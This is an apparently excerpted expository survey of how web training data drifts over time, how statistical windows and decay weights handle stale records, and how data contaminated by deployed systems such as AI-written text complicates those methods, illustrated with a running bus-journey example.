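Models trained on web pages from different years can differ even when no fact has changed. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight identically designed models, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. They measured how much the models varied in the probability they assigned to a test question and its correct answer. This probability varied little for the statement that a force changes the speed of a moving object, but more for the statement that a meteoroid becomes a meteorite when it hits the surface of a planet, although both were equally true in every year. Su and colleagues point out that the year is when a crawler collected a page, and that each year's pages include much older text. The variation may reflect how often a subject came up in each year's pages.

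### Drift in web text since 2013

By 2023 it was fairly clear that web text goes stale as training data. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 respectively. They then trained each model further on labelled examples from the period it would be tested on, but this did not fully remove the disadvantage of starting with text from a different period.

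*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measures the effect year by year in three collections of training text: FineWeb-Edu, which covers 2013 to 2025; DCLM-Baseline, which ends in 2022; and Nemotron-CC, which ends in 2024. All three are drawn from the Common Crawl archive but filtered differently, so a trend that appears in all of them is unlikely to come from one team's filter.

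For each year of each collection, the researchers trained a separate model with 411 million parameters. Every model saw the same amount of text, about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so none had the advantage of more data. They then tested each model on text from every year in its collection. If L(s, t) is the loss of a model trained on year s and tested on year t, the excess loss is:

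ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The subtraction is needed because some years' text is harder to predict than others'. Comparing a 2015 model with a 2020 model on the same 2020 text leaves only the increase in prediction error from training on the wrong year.

In all three collections, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was also larger when a model was trained on the past and tested on the future than the other way round. This is probably because pages collected in 2020 include many from earlier years and often discuss past events, while nothing from 2014 can describe 2020. In terms of the divergence above, old text lacks new words, while new text still contains most old ones. The larger penalty matters more in practice because people train models on past text and use them later.

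Thomas and colleagues measured how much the text had changed by turning each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the lists for each year. Within a single collection, the average shifted by roughly the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, or about half the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline that year. Changing the year can therefore alter the training text about as much as switching to another team's collection.

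Test records go stale too. Thomas and colleagues trained one set of models on all the web text up to a given date and another on only the last five years of it, then asked which would better predict the following year's text. Results on the most recent year's test text identified the better choice 97% of the time across general web pages, medical abstracts and scientific preprints. For general web pages, results on five-year-old test text identified it only 51% of the time, which is about chance. For the abstracts and preprints, old tests remained about as reliable as new ones.

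Some of the drift came from the way Common Crawl collects pages. The mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections. Common Crawl had just extended its crawl to pages within two links of the million most popular sites. Excess loss between text from 2016 and text from 2018 may therefore overstate how much the world had changed.

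AI-written text can't explain all of the drift either, because most of the trends began well before 2022. Documents had been getting longer for years, and their grammar and subjects had been moving steadily away from those of 2013. By contrast, a detector's estimate of AI-written text in FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC stayed flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of phrases such as "rich tapestry". DCLM-Baseline stops too early to contain much chatbot text, yet its excess loss grows with the gap in years as it does in the other collections, so web text from 2021 would have become less useful even without chatbots.

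Thomas and colleagues think AI-written text may have sped up the drift in recent years. Older systems, such as search engines, may also have contributed. If many writers padded their pages to rank higher in search results, as the banana bread writer did, that would help explain why documents got longer, but the measurements don't separate this from other causes.

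## How far back to look and how much to discount old records

Because old records lose their value gradually, a learner has to decide how many of them to use. An estimate from a few recent records depends heavily on chance, and adding older records reduces that dependence but makes the estimate describe the past. Statisticians have worked out the best compromise for simple cases, and ways to get close to it without knowing how fast the world is changing. Nearly all of this work assumes that new records are sound and that the only thing wrong with old ones is that they are out of date.

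### The best window for a steadily changing average

Suppose a passenger times the same bus journey once a day and wants to know the average journey time under today's traffic. Single trips vary around the average with a standard deviation, σ, of 1 minute. Traffic is getting heavier, so the average rises by Δ = 0.01 minutes a day. The passenger estimates today's average from the last k trips.

Averaging k independent trips reduces the variance due to chance from σ² to σ²/k. But the trips are between 0 and k − 1 days old, or (k − 1)/2 days on average, so the estimate is too low by Δ(k − 1)/2. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of this bias:

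MSE(k) = σ²/k + Δ²(k − 1)²/4

A longer window reduces the error from chance and increases the error from staleness. Setting the derivative to zero gives k²(k − 1) = 2σ²/Δ². In a long window k − 1 is close to k, so the best length is roughly:

k* ≈ (2σ²/Δ²)^(1/3)

For the bus this is the cube root of 20,000, or about 27 days. The table gives the errors in minutes for four windows. The total is the square root of the mean squared error.

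| Window | Error from chance | Error from staleness | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 27 days | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 100 days | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 days | 0.03 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

A window of 5 days has about twice the error of the best one, and a window of 1,000 days has more than 20 times the error. The error changes slowly near the best length, so the passenger needs only a rough estimate of Δ. If that estimate were twice or half the true value, the passenger would choose a window of 17 or 43 days, and the error would be about 0.26.

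The best window also depends on how many records arrive in each period. If the passenger had 1,000 timed trips a day instead of one, chance would matter much less and the best window would be 3 days. Valavi and colleagues found the same effect in text, where large datasets lose a greater share of their value with age than small ones.

### How the best window depends on the drift

Under the formula, the best window is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the resulting error is roughly proportional to Δ^(1/3). If traffic worsened eight times as fast, the best window would be about a quarter as long and the error twice as large.

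Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, derive the same rates under the weaker assumption that the average moves by at most Δ per period, in either direction. The bias can then be as large as Δ(k − 1), twice the figure for steady drift, but this changes only the constants. They cite a 1997 result by Barve and Long that no method can improve on the error rate of Δ^(1/3) in general.

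That limit applies to the worst kind of drift. If the average journey time instead moved up or down by 0.01 minutes at random each day, many of the changes would cancel out. The best window would be about 170 days, with an error of about 0.11. The passenger therefore needs to know both how large the changes are and whether they add up.

Similar rates hold for harder problems. A classifier sorts cases into classes, and its VC dimension, ν, measures how many different patterns it can fit. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) explains that the best window for training a classifier is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the error is proportional to (νΔ)^(1/3). *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives the same rates for estimating how often each item on a list occurs, with the number of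 items in place of ν. For the same drift, a word list eight times as long needs a window twice as long and still has twice the error.

In *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) tested how the speed of drift affects which window and classifier work best. They used artificial streams of 5,000 records, changed the probabilities behind half the features every ten records, and compared three classifiers with windows of 20, 50 and 500 records. Under fast drift, the simplest classifier with a window of 20 had the lowest error. When drift was a fifth as fast, a slightly more complex classifier with a window of 50 did best. Under very slow drift, the most complex classifier did best. However, the two more complex classifiers did better with longer windows under fast drift. Zaidi and colleagues explain that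 no window could have given these classifiers good estimates of the changing probabilities, so they gained more from estimating the few fixed ones well.

After a sudden change, the best window length depends on how much time has passed. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares windows of 100 to 2,000 records for a model that detects unusual cases. After the change, the model with the 100-record window adapted fastest, but the one with the 2,000-record window ended up more accurate. The final design uses several models trained with windows of different lengths.

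### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

In practice, Δ is unknown. Early methods adjusted the window by rules of thumb. In FLORA, which Gerhard Widmer and Miroslav Kubat published in its best-known form in 1996, the window shrinks when predictions get worse and grows again when they are stable. ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, uses a statistical test instead. It splits the current window at many points into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that such windows spare the user from setting a size in advance, which is hard to do well.

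Mazzetto and Upfal wanted a method that comes close to the best window even if the distribution changes a little with every record. Their method doesn't try to estimate the drift. It repeatedly asks whether doubling the window would help:

1. Start with the newest record alone, so that r = 1.
2. Make one estimate from the r newest records and another from the 2r newest.
3. If the two estimates differ by no more than an allowance for chance, double r and go back to step 2.
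4. If they differ by more, or the records run out, stop and use the r newest records.

Doubling the window of past records always reduces the error from chance. It may add error from outdated records, but by no more than the difference the two windows would show without chance variation, which the learner can estimate. The difference the learner can allow shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of records in the window, so even slow drift eventually exceeds it.

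In the bus example, drift alone makes the two averages differ by 0.005r minutes, and chance alone typically makes them differ by 1/√(2r). These are equal when r is about 27, which is also the best window. But a method can't reliably stop there, because chance often produces a difference of that size. Mazzetto and Upfal therefore allow a difference of up to four times an upper bound on the error from chance. If that bound is 1/√r, the method will usually stop at 128 trips, with an error of about 0.64 minutes. They prove that the error is at most a constant multiple of what the best window can guarantee, apart from a term that grows extremely slowly. In this case the multiple is nearly three.

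Han and colleagues compare every possible window instead of stopping at the first sign of drift. For each window, they average the records and use their spread to estimate the chance error in that average. They then take the difference between this average and that of each shorter window, and subtract the chance errors of both. The largest result is their estimate of the window's staleness, or zero if no result is positive. They choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated staleness and chance error.

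For example, if the last 100 trips average much less than the last 10, the longer window gets a penalty. If the average changed abruptly K periods ago and has been constant since, the method does as well as someone who knew K, up to a logarithmic factor. Han and colleagues use the method to estimate how well a model performs now, and to choose between two models by averaging the difference in their errors. To choose among more than two, they run a knockout tournament.

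Mazzetto's later algorithm allows new items to appear, which matters for word counts. The earlier method needed a fixed set of items whose size was known in advance. The later one instead estimates from the records how hard the distribution is to learn. Mazzetto's example is an online retailer whose stock changes, but a word list that has to add "vibe coding" has the same problem.

Even with these guarantees, looking for drift may not always help. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, point out that the drift a method finds depends on where it splits the records. If a quantity rises steadily, splitting the records halfway compares two averages, and neither matches the quantity's value at the start or the end. Real data also usually lack a record of when drift happened, so nobody can check whether an alarm was correct.

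Gower-Winter and colleagues compared many methods on 11 streams of real or partly real data. One of the simplest was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, retrained from scratch at intervals on everything seen so far. It often matched or beat methods designed to handle drift. On weather data it was right 79.1% of the time, against 72.1% for a forest trained on only the latest 50 records. On insect data with abrupt changes, it was right 63.2% of the time, against 69.8% for a forest trained on only the latest 500 records. They conclude that the type of model often matters more than whether it responds to drift.

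A method can also react to changes that don't matter for the task. Suppose the passenger predicts journey times from the hour of departure, and trips become more erratic while the average for each hour stays the same. Old trips still show the correct averages, so the passenger should keep them. But the predictions now have larger errors, which many standard measures of drift count as a change. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Brock and Nagler (2026) prove for linear regression that relying on such measures can lead to discarding old data even when the best predictor hasn't moved. Brock and Nagler instead measure how far the best predictor has moved, which explains when old records are safe to keep but doesn't by itself determine a window.

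### Time-decay weights

A window gives a record full weight until it reaches a certain age and no weight afterwards. Time-decay weights fall smoothly with age, usually as λ^a for a record of age a, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.94 and age measured in days, today's trip has a weight of 1, yesterday's has 0.94, and one from 30 days ago has about 0.16.

Three figures describe how quickly such weights fall, assuming one record per period and a long history:

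half-life = ln 2 / ln(1/λ)

mean age = λ/(1 − λ)

effective sample size = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ)

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the half-life as the age at which a record has half the weight of a new one. The other two figures follow from each record's share of the total weight. The weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), so a record of age a has a share of (1 − λ)λ^a. The mean age is the sum of each age multiplied by its share.

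The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would have the same error from chance. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) uses the general formula, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Here that sum is (1 − λ)²/(1 − λ²), which simplifies to (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.94, the half-life is 11.2 periods, the mean age is 15.7 periods and the effective sample size is 32.3 records.

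Under steady drift, the best decay rate does as well as the best window. The mean squared error then depends only on the effective sample size, n, and the mean age of the weighted records, which is (n − 1)/2 for both methods. For the bus, the best λ is about 0.93, which gives an error of 0.23 minutes, the same as the best window. With λ = 0.94 the error is 0.24 minutes.

After a sudden change, decay shifts weight to new data faster than a window does at first, but takes longer to finish. Ten days after the change, a 27-day window still has 63% of its weight on trips from before it, compared with 48% for decay with λ = 0.93. After 27 days, the window has no weight on those trips, but decay still has 14%. In experiments by Zaidi and colleagues, decay did clearly better than windows when drift was fast, with an error rate of 19% against 25%, but the two performed similarly when drift was slow.

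Neither does well when old conditions return. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* points out that exponential weights depend on how recent a record is, not on the conditions that produced it. This winter, they would give last winter's hockey posts less weight than posts from last summer.

Decay weights also require little memory or computation. A learner can update a weighted average by multiplying the old estimate by λ and adding 1 − λ times the new record, then discard the record. Zhao and Zhou (2017), in *Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning*, do the equivalent for linear models. They describe 1/(1 − λ) as a soft version of the window length, since records older than that have less than 37% of the weight of a new one. They suggest choosing λ so that this length matches a period over which the data are fairly stable. Their method had the best accuracy on 15 of 20 datasets, most of them artificial.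 With λ = 0.5, however, old records lost weight so fast that too few still counted, and accuracy was much worse than with equal weights.

### When discounting pays

Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, shows how much the right discount depends on the kind of change. The method weights past tests instead of training records. A developer choosing between models can train each on five past periods, test it on the next, and repeat this along the whole history. Developers usually give all the tests equal weight. Baranovski compared this with using only the latest test and with halving a test's weight for every five periods of age.

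One comparison used US earnings from 1975 to 2025, with each model predicting a full-time worker's hourly pay from a single characteristic. The best predictor was sex through 1982 and education from 1983 on. With 2,000 workers a year, using only the latest year's test detected the change first. The half-life rule didn't detect it until 1988, and weighting all years equally didn't until 1990. With 100 or fewer workers a year, a single year's test was so noisy that relying on it led to errors three to four times those of the half-life rule.

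The other comparison used US flight delays from 2010 to 2025. The hour of departure was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months. In the rest, another predictor was slightly better, usually for only a month or two. With 250 or more flights a month, weighting all past tests equally did best, and using only the latest test did worst because it kept switching to whichever predictor had just done best. The half-life rule was never the worst of the three on either dataset, though with 250 flights a month its error was 2.4 times that of the best decay rate.

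In hindsight, the best λ for large samples was close to 0 for earnings and close to 1 for flights. Baranovski says that choosing λ in advance, without knowing the drift, remains an open problem. Discounting old records helps when changes last and each period has plenty of records, but it mostly adds noise when changes soon reverse.

### Several decay rates, and rates that differ by record

A mixture of decay rates is more flexible than a single rate, which forces a compromise between records that age quickly and records that age slowly. If half of a record's initial weight has a half-life of 1 year and the other half has a half-life of 16 years, the record keeps 73% of its weight after one year and 25% after 16. A single rate that left 73% after one year would leave less than 1% after 16.

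A mixture still gives every record of the same age the same weight. On a forum, though, an explanation of long division stays useful for longer than a post about last night's match. Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, first posted in 2022, let the mixture depend on the record itself. The weight of a record x of age a is:

weight(x, a) = g₁(x)e^(−b₁a) + g₂(x)e^(−b₂a) + … + g₁₆(x)e^(−b₁₆a)

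The sixteen decay rates, b₁ to b₁₆, are fixed in advance and cover a very wide range. A small neural network called the scorer produces the g terms, which set how much each rate counts for a given record. Jain and Shenoy train the main model on the weighted records, then measure its errors on a validation set, a smaller batch of data from just after the training period. They adjust the scorer to reduce those errors in the next round of training, and keep alternating between training the model and adjusting the scorer. Each pass through the data takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as in ordinary training.

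Their largest test used 39 million photos from 2004 to 2014. The model predicted which of 712 regions each photo came from. It trained on photos from the first 54 months, the scorer used the next 6, and the test covered the following 60. In the first year of the test, the method was right 49.1% of the time, against 45.9% for unweighted training. By the fifth year, it was right 47.2% of the time, against 41.0%, a relative gain of 15%. The gain over the best rival method that year was about 9%. Among weighting schemes tested on the same photos, equal weights did worst, followed by a single decay rate, then a mixture of rates, and rates that differed by record did best.

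Jain and Shenoy tested the method on 11 datasets in all, and the gains were smaller on most of them. Five came from the Wild-Time collection, which includes hospital records, news headlines, satellite images and the titles of scientific preprints. On data from after the training period, accuracy was 2.7 to 3.6 points higher than with unweighted training. The method was more accurate than every method it was compared with on four of the five, but on American yearbook portraits it scored 82.8% and another method scored 83.7%.

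On photos of objects such as cameras and laptops, the scorer gave the highest weights to modern-looking objects. A version that wasn't given the photos' dates still gave older photos somewhat lower weights. The scorer had evidently learned what old photos look like, so it can distinguish records of the same age that will stay useful from those that won't.

### Why these methods miss contamination

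All of these methods treat the newest records as the best guide to the learner's target. Brock and Nagler's paper on fast rates explains why some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the next distribution could be completely unrelated to the earlier ones, learning from the past would be hopeless. When all drift is intrinsic, it makes sense to assume that recent conditions are closest to the next ones. But after a deployment, the newest records are also the ones the system may have influenced.

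Suppose that 24 days ago drivers began using a navigation app that sends cars down the bus's street. The city council wants to know how long the journey would take without the app. Only trips from before the deployment date are clean. With λ = 0.94, the share of the weight on trips made since deployment is:

1 − 0.94^24 ≈ 0.77

So 77% of the weight falls on records the app may have influenced. In a 27-day window, the share is 24 out of 27, or 89%. Slowing the decay to λ = 0.98 lowers the share to 38%, but it also raises the mean age of the trips to 49 days, and ordinary traffic growth alone then makes the estimate 0.49 minutes too low. Whatever the value of λ, each trip made since deployment gets more weight than any clean one.

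Adaptive windows can make matters worse. If the app slows the bus suddenly and by enough, ADWIN will detect a difference between the older and newer trips and drop the older ones, though they are the council's only clean records. The methods of Mazzetto and Upfal and of Han and colleagues will avoid windows that reach back far before the deployment date. If drivers take up the app gradually, journey times will drift faster, which calls for a shorter window. All these methods treat performative drift like any other drift. That suits a passenger who wants to know how long tomorrow's trip will take, but not the council, which needs the clean records.

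Learned weights have the same problem, because developers tune them on the newest data. The scorer in Jain and Shenoy's method gives high weights to training examples that improve results on the validation set. If that set contained many AI-generated photos, the scorer could learn to favour training photos that resemble them. Keeping old models doesn't avoid this either. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) describes a system for recurring drift that stores models of earlier conditions and can reuse them. The system weights each model by its errors on the latest batch of labelled records, so it reuses a model from before deployment only if that model predicts the newest records well.

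Giving older records more weight does not always help. Baranovski tried weights that grow with age in a simulation where the most useful feature slowly changed, and this led to the worst of four models even sooner than equal weights did. The simulation had no contamination, so new records were as clean as old ones and more current. To decide when clean old records should get more weight, a learner needs an estimate of how strongly the system has affected the new ones, and none of these methods produces one.

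## When clean old records beat contaminated new ones

A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates when the council should use trips recorded before the navigation app and when it should use those recorded since.

### The break-even date

Suppose drivers began using the app g months ago. Even without it, traffic would have lengthened the average journey by Δ minutes a month. On a share c of the trips since then, the app has sent enough cars down the street to delay the bus by b minutes. The target is what today's average journey time would be without the app.

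The council can average the last month of trips before deployment or the latest month. Both windows contain the same number of trips, so chance affects them about equally. The old average is too low by Δg, because it misses g months of growing traffic. The new average is too high by cb. The two are equally wrong when:

g = cb/Δ

On a quiet street, Δ might be 0.01 minutes a month. If the app delays a quarter of trips by 1 minute, c is 0.25, b is 1 and the old records are better for 25 months. After 10 months, the old records are wrong by 0.10 minutes and the new ones by 0.25. After 50 months, the old records are wrong by 0.50 minutes and the new ones still by 0.25. On the busier street in the earlier example, where traffic added 0.01 minutes every day, the old records would be better for only 25 days.

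In the invented word counts given earlier, the time that an old count stays more accurate than a new one varies even more. If the changes since 2021 had been steady, it would be 175 years for "delve" but less than two years for "vibe coding".

Longer windows change the date slightly, because each average then describes a time before the end of its window. Six-month windows lower both averages by a further 0.025 minutes. This adds to the error of the old records but offsets some of the app's effect on the new ones, so the break-even date comes at 20 months. If the app drew cars away and made the bus faster, the date would be 25 months with windows of either length.

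### When the share, the drift or the shift changes

Usually, c starts near zero and grows as more people use the system. If it grows by r a month, the new records are wrong by rbg after g months and the old ones by Δg, so the old records are better as long as rb is greater than Δ. With r = 0.02, the error of the new records grows twice as fast as that of the old ones until c reaches its maximum of 1 at month 50. From then on the new records are wrong by a constant 1 minute, and the old ones become equally wrong at month 100. With r = 0.005, the new records are better from the start.

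Growth can also slow much earlier. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, estimated that language models had processed at least 7.8% of Korean abstracts in 2024, 20.6% in 2025 and 33.0% in the first eight months of 2026. The spread of vocabulary typical of the models slowed in the second quarter of 2026.

Old records stay useful longer if the drift has no consistent direction. If traffic adds or removes 0.01 minutes at random each month, the average has typically moved by only Δ√g after g months. The break-even date is then (cb/Δ)², or 625 months, more than 50 years. Most real drift probably includes at least a small trend, which would matter more than the random steps over such a long period.

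Retraining can increase b, because a new model learns from records that the previous one has already shifted. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse a model that tags photos. In each round, people tag m new photos themselves and accept the model's tags for k others, and the next model trains on the whole collection. If each model's tags are more biased than its training data by at most δ, the total bias never exceeds:

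δ(m + k)/m = δ/(1 − c)

Here c is k/(m + k), the model's share of the new tags. If b starts at 1 and c is 0.25, retraining could raise b to 1.33 and delay break-even from 25 months to 33. If c is 0.5, retraining could double b and delay break-even from 50 months to 100.

The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its answers. Suppose two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photos are tagged "nurse" and the rest "doctor". A model that always picks the more likely tag will label every photo "nurse", but one that picks tags at random in the same proportions will leave the balance unchanged. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, feedback increased gender bias in photo labels and toxicity in generated text, though results on a simpler image task remained stable. Their analysis assumes that the tags people assign don't drift over time.

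### Mixing old and new records

At the break-even date, the council would do better to use both kinds of record. The old average is 0.25 minutes too low and the new one 0.25 too high, so the midpoint is right apart from chance. With 30 trips in each window and the same day-to-day variation as before, mixing cuts the total error from about 0.3 minutes to less than half that. The weight on the old records that makes the two biases cancel is:

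w = cb/(Δg + cb)

After 50 months, w is one-third. Mixing the two averages can cancel their errors only if the errors have opposite signs. If the app had made the bus faster, both averages would be too low, and the bias of any mixture would lie between theirs.

Companies face a similar problem when they use past experiments to improve the estimate from a new one. Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, derive the best weights when each past experiment has a known bias. The error includes the square of the weighted sum of the biases, so positive and negative biases can offset each other. When the biases are known, adding another experiment never makes the best estimate worse.

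The gain is less certain when the biases are estimated, because the weights then cancel the estimates instead of the true biases. When the biases are large, the result can be worse than ignoring past experiments. Zhang and colleagues therefore also propose a method that uses past experiments only if a statistical test suggests that the bias is small. Their companies have an unbiased new experiment to compare with, but the council doesn't, and it can't calculate w without knowing Δg and cb.

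### Why dates cannot separate drift from contamination

After 25 months, the council finds that the average journey is 0.5 minutes longer than before the app. This tells it only that:

Δg + cb = 0.5

The 0.5-minute increase combines the unknown effects of growing traffic and the app. If traffic caused all of it, the new records are right and the old ones are 0.5 minutes too low. If the app caused all of it, the old records are right and the new ones are 0.5 minutes too high. Timing more trips would measure the total increase more precisely but wouldn't show how much each cause contributed.

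If the council knows that neither effect shortened journeys, the true figure lies between the two averages, and the midpoint is wrong by at most 0.25 minutes. If it doesn't know this, the true figure may lie outside that range. For example, traffic might have added 0.8 minutes and the app removed 0.3.

A month-by-month chart doesn't settle the matter either. A sudden jump could come from the app or from roadworks that started the same week, and a gradual rise could come from heavier traffic or from more drivers using the app. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested two standard drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM, on artificial data with performative drift. ADWIN detected all but the weakest drift when the model in use was causing it, but it can't distinguish that drift from any other kind. DDM, which monitors a model's error for increases, detected no drift because the feedback did not make the predictions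 worse.

The MERIT trial, which tested hospital emergency teams for patients whose condition was deteriorating, shows how easily a background trend can be mistaken for the effect of an intervention. The trial counted cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths. An earlier study had put the rate of these events at 26 per 1,000 admissions. *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* (Chen, Hemming and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rate in the trial's hospitals was already about 7 per 1,000 before the teams started. It then fell slightly further in hospitals with and without teams. Anyone who compared only the old figure with later records from hospitals with teams would have credited the teams with preventing about 20 events per 1,000 admissions.

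### Information that can separate them

The trend before deployment gives one estimate of Δ. If traffic had been adding 0.01 minutes a month for years, and would have kept doing so, it accounts for 0.25 of the 0.5 minutes and the app accounts for the rest. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* describes this method for health research, where analysts compare the level and slope of a series before and after an intervention.

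The weak point is the assumption that the trend would have continued. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes a more cautious approach for studies that compare two groups. This approach assumes that any later difference between the groups' trends is at most some multiple of the largest earlier one. The council could apply the same idea to its trend. If drift since deployment has been no faster than 0.01 minutes a month in either direction, the app has added between 0.25 and 0.75 minutes. If drift could have been twice as fast, the app may have added between 0 and 1 minute.

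The kind of change can also point to its cause. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) extended the trend in word frequencies from 2021 and 2022 to predict their frequencies in 2024. Many words were far more common than predicted, and nearly all of them were matters of style. The excess words of 2020 to 2022, which appeared too early for ChatGPT to have caused them, were nearly all about a subject, such as "coronavirus". Barboza and colleagues also found in experiments that some causes of drift leave distinct patterns. For example, a change in how outcomes arise can reduce a model's accuracy without changing the features of the cases it is given.

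Current cases that the system has not reached give a more direct comparison, whether they exist by chance or because someone set up a holdout group. If journeys on a similar street without the app have become 0.25 minutes longer, that increase is an estimate of Δg. The two streets must have similar traffic trends, and the app must not affect the street without it. If the app moved cars from one street to the other, the comparison would overstate its effect.

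A log of what the system did in each case can help too. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study predictions that influence outcomes, such as a credit score that determines a customer's interest rate. If the score depends only on the customer's details, people with the same details always get the same score. We then generally can't tell, even from a complete log, how a different score would have affected the outcome.

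The bank can estimate the effect if its scores include some randomness, or if it groups customers into a few rate bands, because customers just above and just below a boundary are nearly alike but pay different rates. It can also estimate the effect if the scoring model is more complex than the real link between customers' details and repayment. In all three cases, the bank needs to have recorded its predictions along with the outcomes.

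Researchers can also measure b by running the system themselves. Lee had five language models produce 1,437 Korean abstracts and compared their vocabulary with that of real ones. The models used many of the words that had become more common since 2022 and rarely used most of those that had become less common. The estimated share of abstracts affected still depends on how authors use the models. The minimum for 2026 was 33%, but the estimate was 77 to 97% if authors had models draft abstracts as Lee did. The council could avoid this uncertainty because correcting an average requires only the product cb, which can be the same for a small effect on many trips as for a large effect on a few.

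Lee's study combines several of these checks on 398,296 abstracts. The verb for "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts from 2026, compared with 5.3% expected from the earlier trend. When Lee applied the same single-word measure to years before ChatGPT, the false excess was at most 2.2 percentage points. Counting only words that three language models all classified as style reduced the 33% minimum to 14.7%. Drift in the journals' topics may therefore explain part of the increase but is unlikely to explain all of it.

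### What robust statistics can repair

Without such information, the council might look for a statistical method that tolerates bad records. In the standard model, which Peter Huber published in 1964, each record comes from the distribution of interest with probability 1 − c and from some other, unknown distribution with probability c. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, explains that the average can fail completely because one extreme record can move it any distance. The median is much safer. Part of its error shrinks as records accumulate, but another part, the "cost of contamination", depends on c and remains even with unlimited data.

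The table shows both errors in minutes for the bus, assuming unlimited trips and an app that delays a quarter of them. Without the app, journey times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 minute.

| Delay on affected trips | Error of the average | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3 minutes | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 10 minutes | 2.50 | 0.43 |

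If the app causes 10-minute delays, using the median shortens the break-even time from 250 months to 43. With 1-minute delays, the median makes almost no difference, because a trip that is a minute late looks like any other trip.

No method can guarantee an error below 0.43 minutes if the contaminated quarter of the records could take any values. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) explains why. If a share c of the records is contaminated, two distributions can be made to look identical when the probabilities they give to any event differ by no more than c/(1 − c). For c = 0.25 this limit is one-third, and two bell curves with the same spread as the bus's reach it when their averages are 0.86 minutes apart. Any estimate the council chooses will therefore be wrong by at least 0.43 minutes for one of the two curves.

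Contamination that pushes in one direction, as the app does, is particularly hard to handle. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) shows that the median and Huber's estimator can then converge to the wrong value even with unlimited data. Tukey's estimator, which ignores records far from the rest, does better. But what counts as far depends on a measure of the normal spread, and the usual robust measures of spread are also wrong under contamination.

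An analyst can recover more from contaminated records if the contamination has a known form. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, study bad records that are shifted copies of good ones, much like the delayed trips. If fewer than half the records are bad and the shape of the ordinary variation is known, the analyst can often recover the true average to any desired accuracy. If that variation follows a bell curve, though, the number of records needed grows exponentially with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the exponent by four.

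None of this corrects for old records being out of date. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) considers data in which every record may have shifted slightly and a fraction may be completely wrong, which resembles drift combined with contamination. It shows that a family of existing robust methods still works, but small shifts shared by all the records still affect the estimate. If every old trip is 0.25 minutes too short for today's traffic, the error can't be detected from those trips alone.

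### When the contaminated records agree

Robust methods work best when bad records are few and differ from the rest. But AI systems may produce many records that resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different language models' answers to the same open-ended question had an average similarity of 71 to 82%. If the models err in the same direction, combining text from several of them won't cancel their biases.

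Researchers dispute how unusual this similarity is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the similarity scores had no human baseline. It also re-examined the best-known example, in which 25 models' metaphors about time supposedly formed two main clusters, and found no tight grouping like this among 750 new responses from 15 models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) included a human baseline and found that most pairs of models resembled each other more than people did. This makes the basic claim more credible, even if the first study's example was weak.

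Contaminated records that share the same error do the most damage once they become the majority. Suppose the app delays 60% of trips by 10 minutes. The average is then 6 minutes too high, but the median is 9 minutes too high because most trips are delayed. A filter that removed unusual trips would remove the clean ones.

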